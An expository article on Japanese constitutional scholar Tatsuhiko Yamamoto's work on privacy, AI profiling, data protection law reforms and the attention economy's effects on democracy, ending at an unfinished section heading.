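# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto on AI, the constitution and democracy in Japan

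## From genetic data to a structural theory of privacy

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto (山本龍彦) is a Japanese constitutional lawyer who studies how data systems and artificial intelligence affect the values of Japan's constitution. Born in 1976, he studied law and took a doctorate at Keio University in Tokyo, where he has been a professor of law since 2014, according to a speaker's profile from FIN/SUM (2019), a conference on finance and technology. A profile from the Science Council of Japan also lists him as deputy director of the Keio Global Research Institute, co-director of Keio's X Dignity Center and chair of several government study groups. It gives his major works as *AI and the Constitution*, *The Dilemma of the Attention Economy* and *The Paradox of "Hyper-Individualism"*. These build on two earlier books, 遺伝情報の法理論 (A Legal Theory of Genetic Information) and プライバシーの権利を考える (Thinking about the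 Right to Privacy, 2017).

Three articles of the constitution recur throughout this work. Article 13 begins "All of the people shall be respected as individuals" and then protects life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, so far as these do not interfere with the public welfare. The constitution does not use the word "privacy", and Japanese lawyers derive the right mainly from this article. Article 14 makes everyone equal under the law and forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, creed, sex, social status or family origin. Article 21 guarantees freedom of speech, the press and other expression, and bans censorship. These rights primarily bind the state, but under Japanese law they can also influence relations between private parties to some extent, which matters when an employer or online platform holds the data.

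### Genes and prediction

From the 1990s, American legislatures passed statutes giving genetic information special protection, and scholars argued over whether it deserved it. Supporters of "genetic exceptionalism" said it did, because a genetic test can predict an illness years ahead, its result concerns relatives as well as the patient, and it can carry a stigma. Yamamoto's doctoral thesis took up the dispute from the perspective of the Japanese constitution. According to Keio's three examiners, Osawa, Yasutomi and Koyama (2007), in *山本龍彦君学位請求論文審査報告*, Yamamoto warned against hasty overreaction and wanted to establish first whether existing privacy law could deal with genetic information.

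Yamamoto thought existing legal doctrine could mostly handle genetic test results. They are sensitive medical information and call for care, but cancer, tuberculosis and Hansen's disease (leprosy) raise the same questions of prediction, family and stigma. The DNA profiles that police use to identify people need even less protection. Laboratories take them from stretches of DNA that have almost no connection with a person's traits, which makes them comparable to fingerprints.

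The genome that nobody has read yet does need a new doctrine. Yamamoto called it the "DNA information domain" (DNA情報領域) and argued that it should have almost absolute protection against compulsory testing, because it lies too close to a person's identity for ordinary balancing. Lawyers usually base privacy on the second sentence of Article 13, about the pursuit of happiness. Yamamoto suggested basing protection of the unread genome on the first sentence, about respect for the individual, or on Article 19, which protects freedom of thought and conscience.

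The consequences are clearest in the chapters on jobs and insurance. American law treated genetic discrimination at work as a matter of equality, comparing how an employer handled different applicants. European law concentrated on whether the employer could collect the information at all. Yamamoto preferred the European approach because employers can't see an applicant's genome, so the law can simply keep them from learning about it. Race and sex are usually visible, so the law has to make employers disregard what they see.

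Insurers have a stronger case, because people who know they are likely to fall ill may buy more cover and push up the price for everyone. Yamamoto conceded this in part, arguing that an insurer can fairly blame an applicant for hiding a known result, but hardly for keeping quiet about genes the applicant has never had tested. Yamamoto therefore favoured a British-style rule restricting insurers' access to genetic information through testing. KAKEN, the Japanese database of publicly funded research, lists a later article on genetic information and insurance, which Yamamoto and three co-authors published in 2022.

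In the thesis, Yamamoto again saw no cause for alarm in police DNA databases that held only identification profiles. There still had to be a probable crime and a need to secure evidence, and the police had to use proportionate means. Japan's 2005 rules might not meet these conditions. The greater danger was that a state that kept the leftover samples could later secretly read the rest of the genome, so Yamamoto wanted the police to destroy each sample as soon as they had extracted the profile.

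The examiners approved the thesis unanimously but wanted firmer grounds for its division of genetic data into unread genome, test result and identification profile, on which the whole argument depends. They also wanted a concrete account of what near-absolute protection would involve. Sugimoto (2018), in *遺伝情報の憲法的位置付けへの試論*, later re-examined the category of the DNA information domain and explored a different division, into samples, data and information.

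Much of Yamamoto's later concern with data is already present here. An employer who rejects a healthy applicant on a forecast of illness discriminates by prediction, and the applicant may know nothing about the forecast. Profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, extends the problem to ordinary records. The remedy of keeping employers uninformed works for a genome that nobody has tested, but much less well when the revealing data are already in circulation. The rule about leftover samples applies more readily to profiling, since it deals with what a system makes possible later, whatever its operators intend today.

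### From being left alone to the design of systems

The oldest idea of privacy is a right to be left alone, which the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed in 1890. In a 1964 case about the novel 宴のあと (*After the Banquet*), the Tokyo District Court recognised a version of this right, which protects people from the harm of having their private lives made public without good reason.

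A government computer, however, can hold a file on someone for decades without exposing anything. In 1970 the constitutional scholar Koji Sato proposed a right to control one's own information, that is, to decide how far to disclose it and let others use it. This became the leading view among Japanese constitutional scholars. Sato distinguished core information, such as a person's beliefs or basic facts about their mind and body, from outlying details of their outward life. In principle, the state may not take core information against a person's will. It may collect outlying details for a proper purpose and by proper means, and a privacy problem arises only if it misuses or accumulates them. In *情報プライバシー権の類型化に向けた一考察*, a survey of Japanese privacy theories, Kojiro Murakami (2023) objects that there is no way to tell how much accumulation is too much.

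Yamamoto's 2017 book goes further and sets out the structural theory of privacy, drawing on American scholars who had begun to study the architecture of databases. The theory still starts from a person's control over information about them. But once that information enters a large network, the person can no longer see who passes it to whom, and the permission they gave at the start guarantees little about what happens to it later. Meaningful control must therefore include a claim on how the operator builds and supervises the system. Because a large database also affects society as a whole, the demand for sound design does not rest only on individual complaints. Yamamoto also drops Sato's sharp distinction between core and outlying information, because someone with enough outlying details may infer a core fact from them.

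Murakami admires the change of perspective but has three doubts about the result. First, Yamamoto bases privacy on many values, among them personality, relationships, democracy and resistance to totalitarianism, yet fits them all into a single right. Second, Murakami thinks "control" becomes even vaguer than it was in Sato's theory. Third, a right that covers all personal data may be too strong. Murakami suggests that the law could instead protect a core fact as core information only once someone has actually inferred it. The first two doubts are persuasive, but the protection Murakami suggests seems to come too late, since the person concerned will often have no way of knowing that anyone has drawn the inference.

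### The resident registry case

The theory's main test in Japanese law is Juki-net, the network that links the residents' registers of Japan's municipalities. Before a 1999 reform, each municipality used only its own register. Juki-net sends each resident's name, date of birth, sex and address, with an eleven-digit code and a record of changes, to a prefectural server and then to a national one. By April 2005, officials could use these data for 275 kinds of administrative work. The system did not require residents' consent, and some residents sued to have their codes deleted. In November 2006 the Osaka High Court ruled in their favour. It held that Article 13 guarantees a right to control one's own information, including even a name or a string of digits.

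The residents lost in the Supreme Court of Japan on 6 March 2008. The court accepted that Article 13 protects people's liberty not to have their personal information disclosed to third parties or the public "without good reason", but it held that running the network without consent did not infringe that liberty.

The judgment describes the safeguards in detail. Officials could not use the data beyond their assigned tasks. Using the code to link the data with other files was a disciplinary offence, and officials who collected confidential documents for such a purpose faced criminal punishment. No single body had central control of the information the various offices handled. Each prefecture had a council to examine data protection. The High Court had itself found that security measures were strict and that there was no concrete risk of a leak through a security failure.

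Yamamoto read this as a review of the system's structure. *自己情報コントロール権をめぐって* (Sogabe and Yamamoto 2020) is a published dialogue on the right to control one's own information. In it, Masahiro Sogabe, a constitutional scholar at Kyoto University and a critic of that right, credited Yamamoto with noticing the "structural review" (構造審査) early and remarked that the idea had spread quickly through the field. Yamamoto explained how structural review connects with control. In his account, a statute that lets officials use data without a person's consent is a collective decision that stands in for that person's own, and it can justify only the uses it permits. In a wide network nobody can assume that the data will stay within those limits, so the constitution requires a structure, including oversight bodies, that keeps them there.

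This explains the judgment well, but it also shows that the theory may achieve little in court. Many of the safeguards were prohibitions backed by penalties, and the prefectural councils were there to investigate and deliberate. A court that reviews design needs some idea of how bad a design must be to fail, and a case in which the system passed gives little guidance. The Supreme Court also upheld the later national identification number system in March 2023, in a ruling that *Constitutional Aspects of the National Identification Number System in Japan* (Fuchi, 2024) calls narrow.

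### Whether control belongs at the centre

Yamamoto emphasises structure but keeps individual control at the centre of privacy, a position the critics reject. Otonashi, in *プライバシー権の再構成*, proposes replacing control with a right to the proper handling of one's information. Sogabe, in *自己情報コントロールは基本権か*, had asked in 2018 whether control is a basic right at all, and in the dialogue supported a similar replacement.

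Sogabe's reasons are practical. Outside the most sensitive matters, consent is mostly a means of preventing misuse. People cannot read and weigh every privacy policy, so relying on consent protects them poorly. Statutes allow much processing without consent, and few constitutional scholars object. Sogabe also pointed to a bill then before parliament to amend the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), Japan's general data protection law. The bill would forbid businesses to use personal information improperly, which is hard to explain if a person's consent settles the matter. Sogabe thought that even the duty to guard against leaks, which is central to structural review, fit a right to proper handling better than a right to control.

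Yamamoto agreed with most of this as a description but rejected the conclusion. Many rights are means to something else. A street demonstration is a means of expressing political opinions, and constitutional scholars still treat it as protected. If people cannot give meaningful consent under present conditions, the state should improve those conditions, for example by using competition law against dominant platforms and encouraging clearer interfaces. Control also does not require a click for every transfer of data. Yamamoto expects it to shift towards a few larger decisions, such as which platform or "information bank" (a trusted body that manages a person's data) to rely on. People might make better decisions if they were asked for consent less often.

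An example of Yamamoto's shows the real disagreement. Suppose that someone you dislike, or whose view of the world you reject, holds a complete digital copy of you and handles it impeccably. A right to control lets you take the copy back, while a right to proper handling does not, as long as the handling stays proper. Sogabe accepted that control matters most where it lets a person refuse disclosure that would do them no objective harm. But Yamamoto also allows other legitimate interests to outweigh control, and Sogabe said that if courts then decide against the person who refuses, little remains of the right's special value.

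Case law does not settle the question. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled against a university that, for security purposes, had passed on details of people attending a lecture by China's president, Jiang Zemin, when it could easily have asked them first. Yamamoto stresses the passages about disclosure against a person's will and finds in them a right to choose whom to share information with. Kunifumi Saito reads the ruling as one about betrayed expectations, and both readings fit the text. In *プライバシーにおける「自律」と「信頼」*, Saito would keep autonomy for the core of private life and protect outlying information through duties of trust. Sogabe and Yamamoto ended up close on the practical questions, and both said so. Yamamoto's version also lets people opt out when they have no misuse to prove, which is worth having if data increasingly stand in for people.

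### Search engines and contact tracing

The idea of an exit is harder to apply to search engines, because the person in the results never chose to share anything with the search company. Nobuyuki Sato (2017), in *最高裁は「忘れられる権利」を否定したのか*, explains that people try to remove the search result instead of the original page because copies of the page can survive anywhere on the internet, and most readers find them through a search. Removing the link can therefore do more than deleting one copy.

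The case that reached the Supreme Court was brought by a man who had been arrested over child prostitution and had paid a fine of 500,000 yen. More than three years later, a search still brought up reports of the arrest. A district court took up the idea of a "right to be forgotten", but the High Court denied that it had any independent meaning. On 31 January 2017, the Supreme Court of Japan ruled against the man. Murata (2017) points out in *プライヴァシー侵害による差止請求権と「忘れられる権利」* that the court never mentioned the phrase. The court weighed privacy against the reasons for showing the search result, and would order removal only where privacy clearly outweighed them.

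Kakumoto, in *ロボット型検索エンジンと私法上のプライバシー*, notes that the tests in earlier privacy rulings did not always include the word "clearly". Kakumoto thinks the word was added partly because an algorithm produces the results under a company's general policy, and that the test with this word could also apply to other harms in which algorithms play a part.

The 2020 dialogue does not discuss this decision, but its reasoning can be applied here. Yamamoto treats the right to stop someone using one's data as a way to end a relationship in which trust has been lost. A search result also serves readers and publishers, whose freedom Article 21 protects, so one person's wish to withdraw cannot decide the matter alone. Yamamoto accepts balancing, which is compatible with the court's method, but this does not settle whether privacy should have to clearly outweigh the competing interests. A structural approach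 would also require examining how a search company handles removal requests in general.

Contact tracing raised the problem of designing for privacy in an emergency. In 2020 Yamamoto gave an invited talk to Japan's national association of constitutional scholars on privacy and the country's COVID-19 contact-confirmation app, and he later co-edited a volume on the coronavirus and the law. KAKEN lists both. The closest parallel in his earlier work is the rule for police DNA samples. Applied to an epidemic, that rule would require the authorities to delete contact records after using them to warn people, before anyone found another use for them.

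## AI profiling and the "virtual slum"

In December 2017 Yamamoto presented a paper on profiling to a study group at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). *プロファイリングの法的諸論点（試論）* (Legal Issues in Profiling) examines the subject from the standpoint of constitutional law. Japanese companies had already started to profile people. SoftBank was introducing IBM's Watson into graduate recruitment. It had also announced a personal loan service with Mizuho Bank, in which an AI would score borrowers using their account records and phone bills, and applicants could get a decision within thirty minutes.

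### Applicant X

The paper's main scenario follows X, a fourth-year university student who applies to a telecoms company, Y. Y uses an AI to predict how suitable each applicant is, and keeps secret what data the AI uses and how it weighs them. Y turns X down. X discovers that the AI uses social media as well as the application form, and wonders whether the reason was an online friendship with a civic activist or a "like" some years ago for a photograph of a foreign dissident. X takes a job in a fast-food restaurant, applies again the next year and is rejected again. Companies B and C, which use the same system, also reject X. When X asks Y to explain, Y cites trade secrecy.

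X moves between low-paid jobs at employers that have no such system, studies business independently and, at thirty, applies for a bank loan to start a company. The bank's AI rejects the application, again without giving reasons, and X can't tell whether the years of low-paid work were the cause. Many other people are in the same position, but X avoids them because of a rumour that contact with them on social media lowers a person's score further. Then a health-monitoring service sends a message to X's phone saying that X appears to be depressed and should take care.

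Yamamoto based the story on *The Scored Society*, a 2014 article by the American legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote of a "negative spiral". Yamamoto's own term for where X ends up is a "virtual slum", the group of people shut out of jobs, credit and other opportunities by AI scores without learning why.

X's fate depends on several things going wrong together: competing employers share one system, no one ever gives a reason, and each refusal makes the next more likely. If B and C had used software that produced different results from Y's, X might have found a job in the second year. The story therefore works better as a test of what the law would allow than as a forecast.

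Yamamoto's popular book of the same year, おそろしいビッグデータ (Frightening Big Data), describes a case of persuasion. A man in his thirties has begun to worry about metabolic syndrome. A health-food company infers this from his browsing and location data, and asks a news portal to show only him several days of stories about the health risks. Once his behaviour shows that he has become more anxious, the company sends him advertisements for diet food. The company uses its prediction to make him easier to sell to, not to refuse him anything. Yamamoto also feared the use of this technique in elections.

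### Judging a person by a segment

Yamamoto's central objection to AI profiling is based on the principle of respect for the individual in Article 13. A profiling system finds that people who share certain attributes, a "segment", tend to repay loans late or do badly in a job. It then applies that probability to anyone who matches. The result describes the segment, and the applicant may be nothing like the rest of it. Staff may still treat the score as a description of the applicant, because people tend to trust computer output. Even staff who understand the difference may rely on the score, since looking further takes time and money.

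Yamamoto thinks this resembles the world before modern constitutions, when a person's status determined in advance how they could live. That system was somewhat efficient. Respect for the individual meant accepting the extra work of assessing people one at a time, and AI scoring threatens to undo this.

Yamamoto argues that AI profiling differs from the crude categories employers have always used, such as the name of an applicant's university, in the amount of data, the range of traits it covers and its air of scientific objectivity, which makes mistakes harder to correct. It also uses correlations that no one would expect, such as one between curly fries and intelligence. An applicant who knows that grades matter can work on them, but one who has no idea what matters can only become cautious about everything, as X does in worrying about an old "like". Without reasons for the score, X can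 neither dispute it nor improve it.

The third part of Yamamoto's argument concerns people's past records. Predictions usually improve with more data, so operators have a reason to keep and use old ones. Yamamoto counters this with two Supreme Court decisions. One, the 1994 *Gyakuten* case, concerned a work of non-fiction that revealed a man's criminal record more than twelve years after the events, by which time he had built a new life in a big city where he was unknown. The court recognised his interest in not having his rehabilitation disrupted, and said it made no difference whether a public body or a private person had published the facts. Yamamoto derives from this a freedom to start one's life again, which may sometimes require removing the stigma of old data.

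In 2013 the court struck down a rule that gave children born outside marriage a smaller share of an inheritance. It reasoned that the law may not disadvantage children for something they could not choose or change. Yamamoto concludes that some information, such as inborn traits, may have to be left out of a prediction even if it would make the prediction more accurate.

Both precedents would have to be extended to cover X. The first concerned publication and the second a statute, while a bank's private use of old payment records involves neither. The precedents are good evidence of what the court thinks respect for the individual protects, but they don't show that it would impose the same limits on a lender.

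### Inherited bias and new outcasts

Article 14, on equality, covers the more familiar danger of discrimination caused by biased data. Boston used GPS data from residents' smartphones to survey its roads, and found that repairs would go mostly to richer districts because many people on low incomes had no smartphone. St George's Hospital in Britain used its past admissions to build an algorithm for finding good medical students. Those admissions had disadvantaged women and ethnic minorities, and the algorithm repeated the pattern.

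Better data would help in both cases, but this creates what Yamamoto calls a privacy dilemma. People who refuse to hand over their data also become under-represented, and the system may then serve them badly, so a right to control one's information could disadvantage those who use it most.

The virtual slum is harder to fit into equality law because its members share a low score and may have no race, sex or social origin in common. Yamamoto's slides for MIC, *憲法調和的なAI社会は可能か？* (Is an AI Society in Harmony with the Constitution Possible?), put a question mark after "new discrimination" and describe the group as an "inferior" segment. Members of such a group have little chance to organise because they don't know who the others are.

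### Is inferring the same as acquiring?

Japan's data protection law, the APPI, normally requires a business to get a person's consent before acquiring sensitive details such as medical history, criminal record, race and creed. Companies can use profiling to avoid this rule, because they can often infer something like a diagnosis of depression from ordinary records. Yamamoto argued that the law should treat some AI inferences as acquisition, which would require consent.

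Support for this comes from the *After the Banquet* case, where the court also held that an untrue story could invade someone's privacy if readers could reasonably take it for fact. Yamamoto applies the same test to a prediction on a screen. One advantage of the test is that it also covers convincing mistakes, since someone can lose a job over a false label of depression as easily as over a true one.

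Two leading specialists in data protection law took the idea seriously without adopting it. Katsuya Uga wrote in a 2016 commentary on the APPI that it raised an important question of interpretation. Shizuo Fujiwara generally denies that inference is acquisition, but said it might be better to leave room for that reading where a person's creed was at stake. In April 2017 MIC issued guidelines that told broadcasters to take care not to infer sensitive information from viewing histories. Yamamoto called this Japan's first regulation of profiling.

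The law does not regulate the inferences people make in their heads, and Akemi Yokota, a scholar of administrative law then at Chiba University, notes in *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学* (2019) that the theory has to explain why software should be different. Yamamoto's points about scale and apparent objectivity go some way towards an answer. Two other problems seem more serious. A job applicant can hardly refuse consent, and a system may give lower scores to people whose records look like those of depressed people without ever producing the label "depressed". A rule about acquisition would miss the second problem, so the law would also have to control how organisations use their predictions.

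### Excluded data, due process and a human who can say no

One remedy is for lawmakers to decide which information a system must not use, and to accept some loss of accuracy. The slides also list "algorithmic affirmative action", which presumably means adjusting a system in favour of groups it would otherwise disadvantage. The two proposals can conflict, because an operator who corrects scores for a group must know who belongs to it.

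Yamamoto looked mainly to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for due process. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and electronic recruitment without human involvement, so X could have invoked Article 22 against both Y and the bank. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where legislation authorises it, or where the person has explicitly agreed. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

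The rule applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could have an employee approve every score and claim that a human had decided. EU guidelines of October 2017, which the paper quotes at length, rule this out by requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and that the review be more than a "token gesture". Companies must also give people meaningful information about the logic of the decision, though not the whole algorithm. In one example, a car insurer explains that dangerous driving raises premiums and offers an app with tips on how to lower them. Yamamoto connects this with the freedom to start again, since people who know what counted against them can change it.

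The paper's American example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). An African American defendant objected that the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 pieces of information to rate the risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to treat them as final. It also required that judges be warned that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and that some research had raised concerns that the program unfairly classified minority offenders as high-risk.

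Yamamoto thought these conditions important but also reported a severe criticism from the *Harvard Law Review*: judges cannot evaluate the program and are under strong pressure to use it, so they will rely on it regardless of the warnings. The criticism also shows the limits of a rule like Article 22. A judge with full authority passed the sentence in *Loomis*, so the decision was not "solely" automated, but the score may still have influenced it.

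By 2019 Yamamoto was applying the structural approach to this problem. *From "Action" Based Regulation to "Structure" Based Regulation in AI Networked Society* points out that the meaning of Article 22 is unsettled and that outsiders will struggle to identify any single act that breaches it. It suggests shifting regulation towards how an organisation governs its systems. Yamamoto also led a joint project with the electronics company NEC on "human rights by design". Keio University Global Research Institute's *Review of Check Point List on Implementation of "Human Rights-By-Design" in Society* describes the project's aim as a checklist to help businesses build privacy, non-discrimination and autonomy into AI systems from the start.

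### *AI and the Constitution* and its first critics

Yamamoto edited AIと憲法 (*AI and the Constitution*, 2018), which applied these questions to schools, courts, criminal justice, markets and elections, and wrote its preface, introduction and first chapter. In the preface, Yamamoto disputes the common belief that a constitution only restrains the state, arguing that it also obliges the state to act so that constitutional principles hold in the marketplace. The argument about X depends on this duty because Y and the bank are private companies.

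The introduction describes profiling as a cycle in which an organisation collects data, finds patterns in them, applies the patterns to a particular person, uses the result, and then tracks what happens to improve the next prediction. According to the first chapter, the main danger to the individual arises at the third of these stages, when the patterns are applied. Pooling data that identify no one does not necessarily infringe privacy directly, but the risk of identification grows as the operator adds attributes. The chapter praises the GDPR for requiring what the chapter calls a "centaur" model, in which people and AI make up for each other's weaknesses. It also supports information banks and a right to move one's data to another company.

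Yokota welcomed the book as a guide to public law in the age of AI, and took it to a study group of specialists in politics, public administration and administrative law. Some members were unconvinced, and asked whether impersonal processing would be better where a statute already fixes the conditions for a decision, since it leaves officials less room to be arbitrary. Yokota answered that some circumstances can't be expressed as numbers, and that a system may overlook people who stay out of its data. But Yokota also admitted that the public may prefer an AI that seems trustworthy to officials who don't, and asked what Article 22 is for. It might be meant to make someone responsible, to ensure that humans are judged by humans, or to guarantee reasons that people can understand.

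The reasons for the rejection matter most to X, who would have been just as lost if a human recruiter had rejected X without explanation. Human judgement does have one advantage in this scenario, since recruiters at three companies will probably disagree with one another. But overall, Yamamoto makes a stronger case for explanations and a chance to object than for human decisions as such.

Yokota observes that even an official who understands an AI's output may be unable to explain it to the applicant. Yokota worries more that profiling could weaken public support for safeguards for minorities. People accept these safeguards partly because they can imagine needing them one day, which becomes harder to imagine if profiling keeps different groups from meeting.

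### Rikunabi

The Japanese government had meanwhile begun to issue guidance, but someone like X could not enforce it. In July 2017 an MIC council proposed that AI developers try to prevent unfair discrimination arising from prejudice in training data. The Cabinet Office published its Human-Centric AI Social Principles in March 2019. According to Yusuke Iino's *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (2024), these state that AI can bring society great benefits, but call for appropriate development and use because its effects are so large. The Cabinet Office's 2023 membership list for the council responsible for the principles includes executives, engineers, lawyers and a representative of the Japan Medical Association.

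In 2017, Yamamoto compared Japanese data law to a castle with a carefully built outer moat and an undefended keep. The moat was the rules on leaks and on passing data to third parties, and the keep was profiling, which a government outline had set aside for further study in 2014 and the amended APPI then left out.

One example is the 2019 scandal over Rikunabi, a job site for students with about 800,000 members in each graduating year. The site had been selling employers a score for how likely an applicant was to withdraw or turn down an offer. According to the operator Recruit Career's own account, *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive regarding "Rikunabi DMP Follow"* (2019), the company looked at how an employer's applicants from the previous year had used the site, found patterns among those who had dropped out, and compared current applicants with those patterns. Scores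 ran from 0 to 1 but were not percentages, and some clients received them as rows of stars. Recruit Career scored 74,878 people and gave results to 34 employers, who had to promise not to use them in selection.

At first the employers sent only ID numbers and browser cookies, and matched the scores to names themselves. From March 2019 they sent names, so Recruit Career rewrote its privacy policy to obtain consent, but failed to update some of the site's pages. On 26 August the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's data regulator, found that the company had passed on the data of 7,983 people without their consent and that the policy's explanation was unclear. In September the Tokyo Labor Bureau found a breach of the Employment Security Act, according to Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Directive from the Tokyo Labor Bureau to Recruit Career Co., Ltd* (2019). The commission issued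 a second set of notices on 4 December. Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive from the Personal Information Protection Commission* (2019) reports that one of them criticised its subsidiary Recruit, which had used the scores as a client, for not properly telling applicants what it would do with their information.

As in the story of X, students did not know about a prediction that could have affected their careers. The case differs in that the score measured loyalty rather than ability, and the notices do not establish that any employer rejected someone because of it. The legal response closely fits Yamamoto's castle. The August findings dealt with consent, safeguards and the transfer of data, and identified 7,983 people, about 11% of those scored. They did not prohibit companies from predicting a student's loyalty from browsing records or require them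 to show the student the result.

### The reforms of 2020 and 2026

In a 2017 paper, Yamamoto called for legislation on profiling but left much of its design open. He asked whether the rules belonged in the APPI or in separate laws for each industry, and how far they should control data collection, the profiling itself or the use of its results.

The 2020 reform of the APPI approached profiling indirectly. Takechi (2023), in *リクナビ事件のその後*, a study of the aftermath of Rikunabi, picks out four changes:

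- Businesses may not use personal information in ways that could encourage illegal or unjust acts.
- People can demand that a business stop using or delete their data if it threatens their rights or legitimate interests, and not only after certain breaches of the law.
- A company needs to confirm consent before it passes on data that it can't link to a person but the recipient can. This closes the cookie route that Recruit Career had used.
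- People can see the records of transfers of their data to third parties.

The minister responsible told parliament that these rules were a "first step" on profiling. New guidelines then required businesses to disclose the analysis as well as its purpose, so a company that calculates credit scores from people's behaviour must say so. A 2022 amendment to the Employment Security Act put similar duties on job sites, which must also try to publish the main factors behind their rankings.

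X would now have a better chance of learning that Y used profiling. But Takechi points out that the law still did not require Y to reveal which data it had used, how it had analysed them or what result it had reached, so an applicant had almost no way to check whether the score was accurate or fair. Takechi also found it unclear whether the ban on improper use covered unintended bias. The study proposes a duty to explain, help from experts or trade unions for people who can't follow the explanation, and compulsory measures to ensure accuracy and fairness.

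Parliament passed the next major privacy reform on 10 July 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) describes it as loosening restrictions on data for AI while strengthening safeguards against misuse. Businesses may now obtain personal data, including sensitive data, without consent if they use them only for statistics or AI development. Before the vote, the magazine *FACTA* (2026) warned of a future in which people are rated and discriminated against based on data, and reported that the Japan Medical Association also considered the plan extremely dangerous.

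The exception covers the early stages of Yamamoto's cycle, in which a developer gathers data and looks for patterns. Yamamoto had accepted that these stages need not infringe privacy if the data identify no one. The exception does not permit applying the finished model to a job applicant, which is a different use. But easier development will probably produce more such models, which makes protection at the later stage more important.

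The reform is stricter on enforcement. In the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), Uga said that the old conditions for ordering a company to comply were so demanding that the commission had issued only one emergency order in twenty years. The new law relaxes these conditions and introduces limited fines. It also provides for action against companies that misuse the data of more than 1,000 people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, yapay zekayı desteklemek için kişisel verilerin kullanılabilmesini sağlayan yasayı kabul etti* (2026). The commission's secretariat had also studied letting organisations sue on behalf of groups of people, but the government left this out, to Uga's regret.

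Group lawsuits might have helped people in the virtual slum, who each know too little to sue alone. Tougher orders and fines depend on the regulator noticing a problem, and a company can leave thousands of people in X's position without leaking any data or breaking a promise about how it will use their data. To challenge that treatment, X would first need the explanation that Y refused to give.

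## The attention economy, elections and "information health"

In 2017 Yamamoto extended the argument about profiling to elections. A campaign that can predict voters' opinions and worries from ordinary data can tell each of them something different. The platform can also influence the result by choosing who sees what, which the American legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "digital gerrymandering". Traditional gerrymandering redraws constituency boundaries to help one party. Zittrain imagined the head of Facebook favouring one candidate and having the site remind only that candidate's likely supporters to vote. The reminders would contain nothing false, and people who didn't get one would have no way of knowing that others did.

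The idea came from an experiment that Robert Bond and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2012. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. About 600,000 users saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw nothing. Among the users whom the researchers checked against public voting records, those who saw their friends' faces were about 0.4% more likely to have voted than those who saw nothing, while the plain reminder made no difference. The researchers estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, mostly among friends of the people who saw it. Facebook did not favour a party, and the effect on each person was tiny, but even a small effect could change the result of an election as close as that of 2000, when George W. Bush won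 Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

### Cambridge Analytica

In political microtargeting, a campaign sends different messages to small groups of voters based on their data. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. According to a former employee, Christopher Wylie, it looked for people who were unusually prone to conspiracy theories or had traits such as narcissism, and tried to inflame their emotions through Facebook groups, adverts and articles. The media law scholar Eijiro Mizutani described the case to a council on democracy that Yamamoto chaired for the internet company LY Corporation. Mizutani added that it remains unclear to what extent such data was used in the 2016 US presidential election (council's final report, 2024).

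Yamamoto treats the case as a reason for stronger data protection. In slides for an MIC study group on digital space, Yamamoto points out that the firm had analysed people's psychological vulnerability to false information. Regulating profiling and giving people more control over their data could therefore stop the manipulation "upstream", before anyone writes a message.

In the same slides, Yamamoto argues that public discussion of a shared set of reliable facts gives politics its democratic legitimacy and helps make its decisions sensible. Microtargeting makes this discussion harder because opponents and journalists can't answer a message they never see, and voters who have received different messages have less in common to discuss. If a campaign has also exploited voters' weaknesses without their noticing, the winner has a weaker claim to have been freely chosen.

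The evidence that such targeting changes votes is much weaker than public fear of it would suggest. Britain's data regulator reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used widely available methods, and that people inside the business had doubted how reliable they were. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate in US general elections. Yamamoto's objection to secret profiling still holds, because people have an interest in keeping others from profiling their weaknesses, even if the profiles are useless. The argument about legitimacy depends more on the manipulation having worked.

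### From ideas to stimuli

Yamamoto came to see manipulation, false news and online abuse as products of one business model, the attention economy. People now receive far more information than they have time for, so their attention is scarce and valuable. Platforms and publishers sell it to advertisers, who often pay by the number of views. Recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees next, therefore favour whatever keeps that user looking.

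Yamamoto combines this with psychology's distinction between fast, automatic "System 1" thinking and slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. Shocking or infuriating content triggers System 1, and a reflexive click earns as much as a considered one. Yamamoto says a "competition of ideas" thus becomes a "competition of stimuli", in which newspapers also have to compete.

Advertising paid for news long before the internet. In the nineteenth century, some American papers cut their price to one cent and relied on advertising revenue. But as Mizutani explained to LY Corporation's council, a newspaper sold readers a bundle, in which entertainment helped pay for serious reporting. A recommender system breaks up the bundle and shows each reader the pieces most likely to hold their attention.

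Yamamoto's example is the earthquake that struck the Noto peninsula on 1 January 2024. False posts spread on X, formerly Twitter, including invented calls for rescue. The previous year, X had begun sharing advertising revenue with paying users whose posts drew enough views, so these users could now earn money by posting about a disaster. Yamamoto compares deleting such posts one at a time to a game of whack-a-mole, in which moles will keep appearing until someone improves the soil.

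Money can't be the only reason people spread false posts. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, when Twitter did not yet pay users in this way, a man posted a picture of a lion that had supposedly escaped from the zoo, and thousands of people shared it. But payments make it profitable to produce false posts in bulk, so ending the payments should at least reduce the number of such posts.

### Three versions of information health

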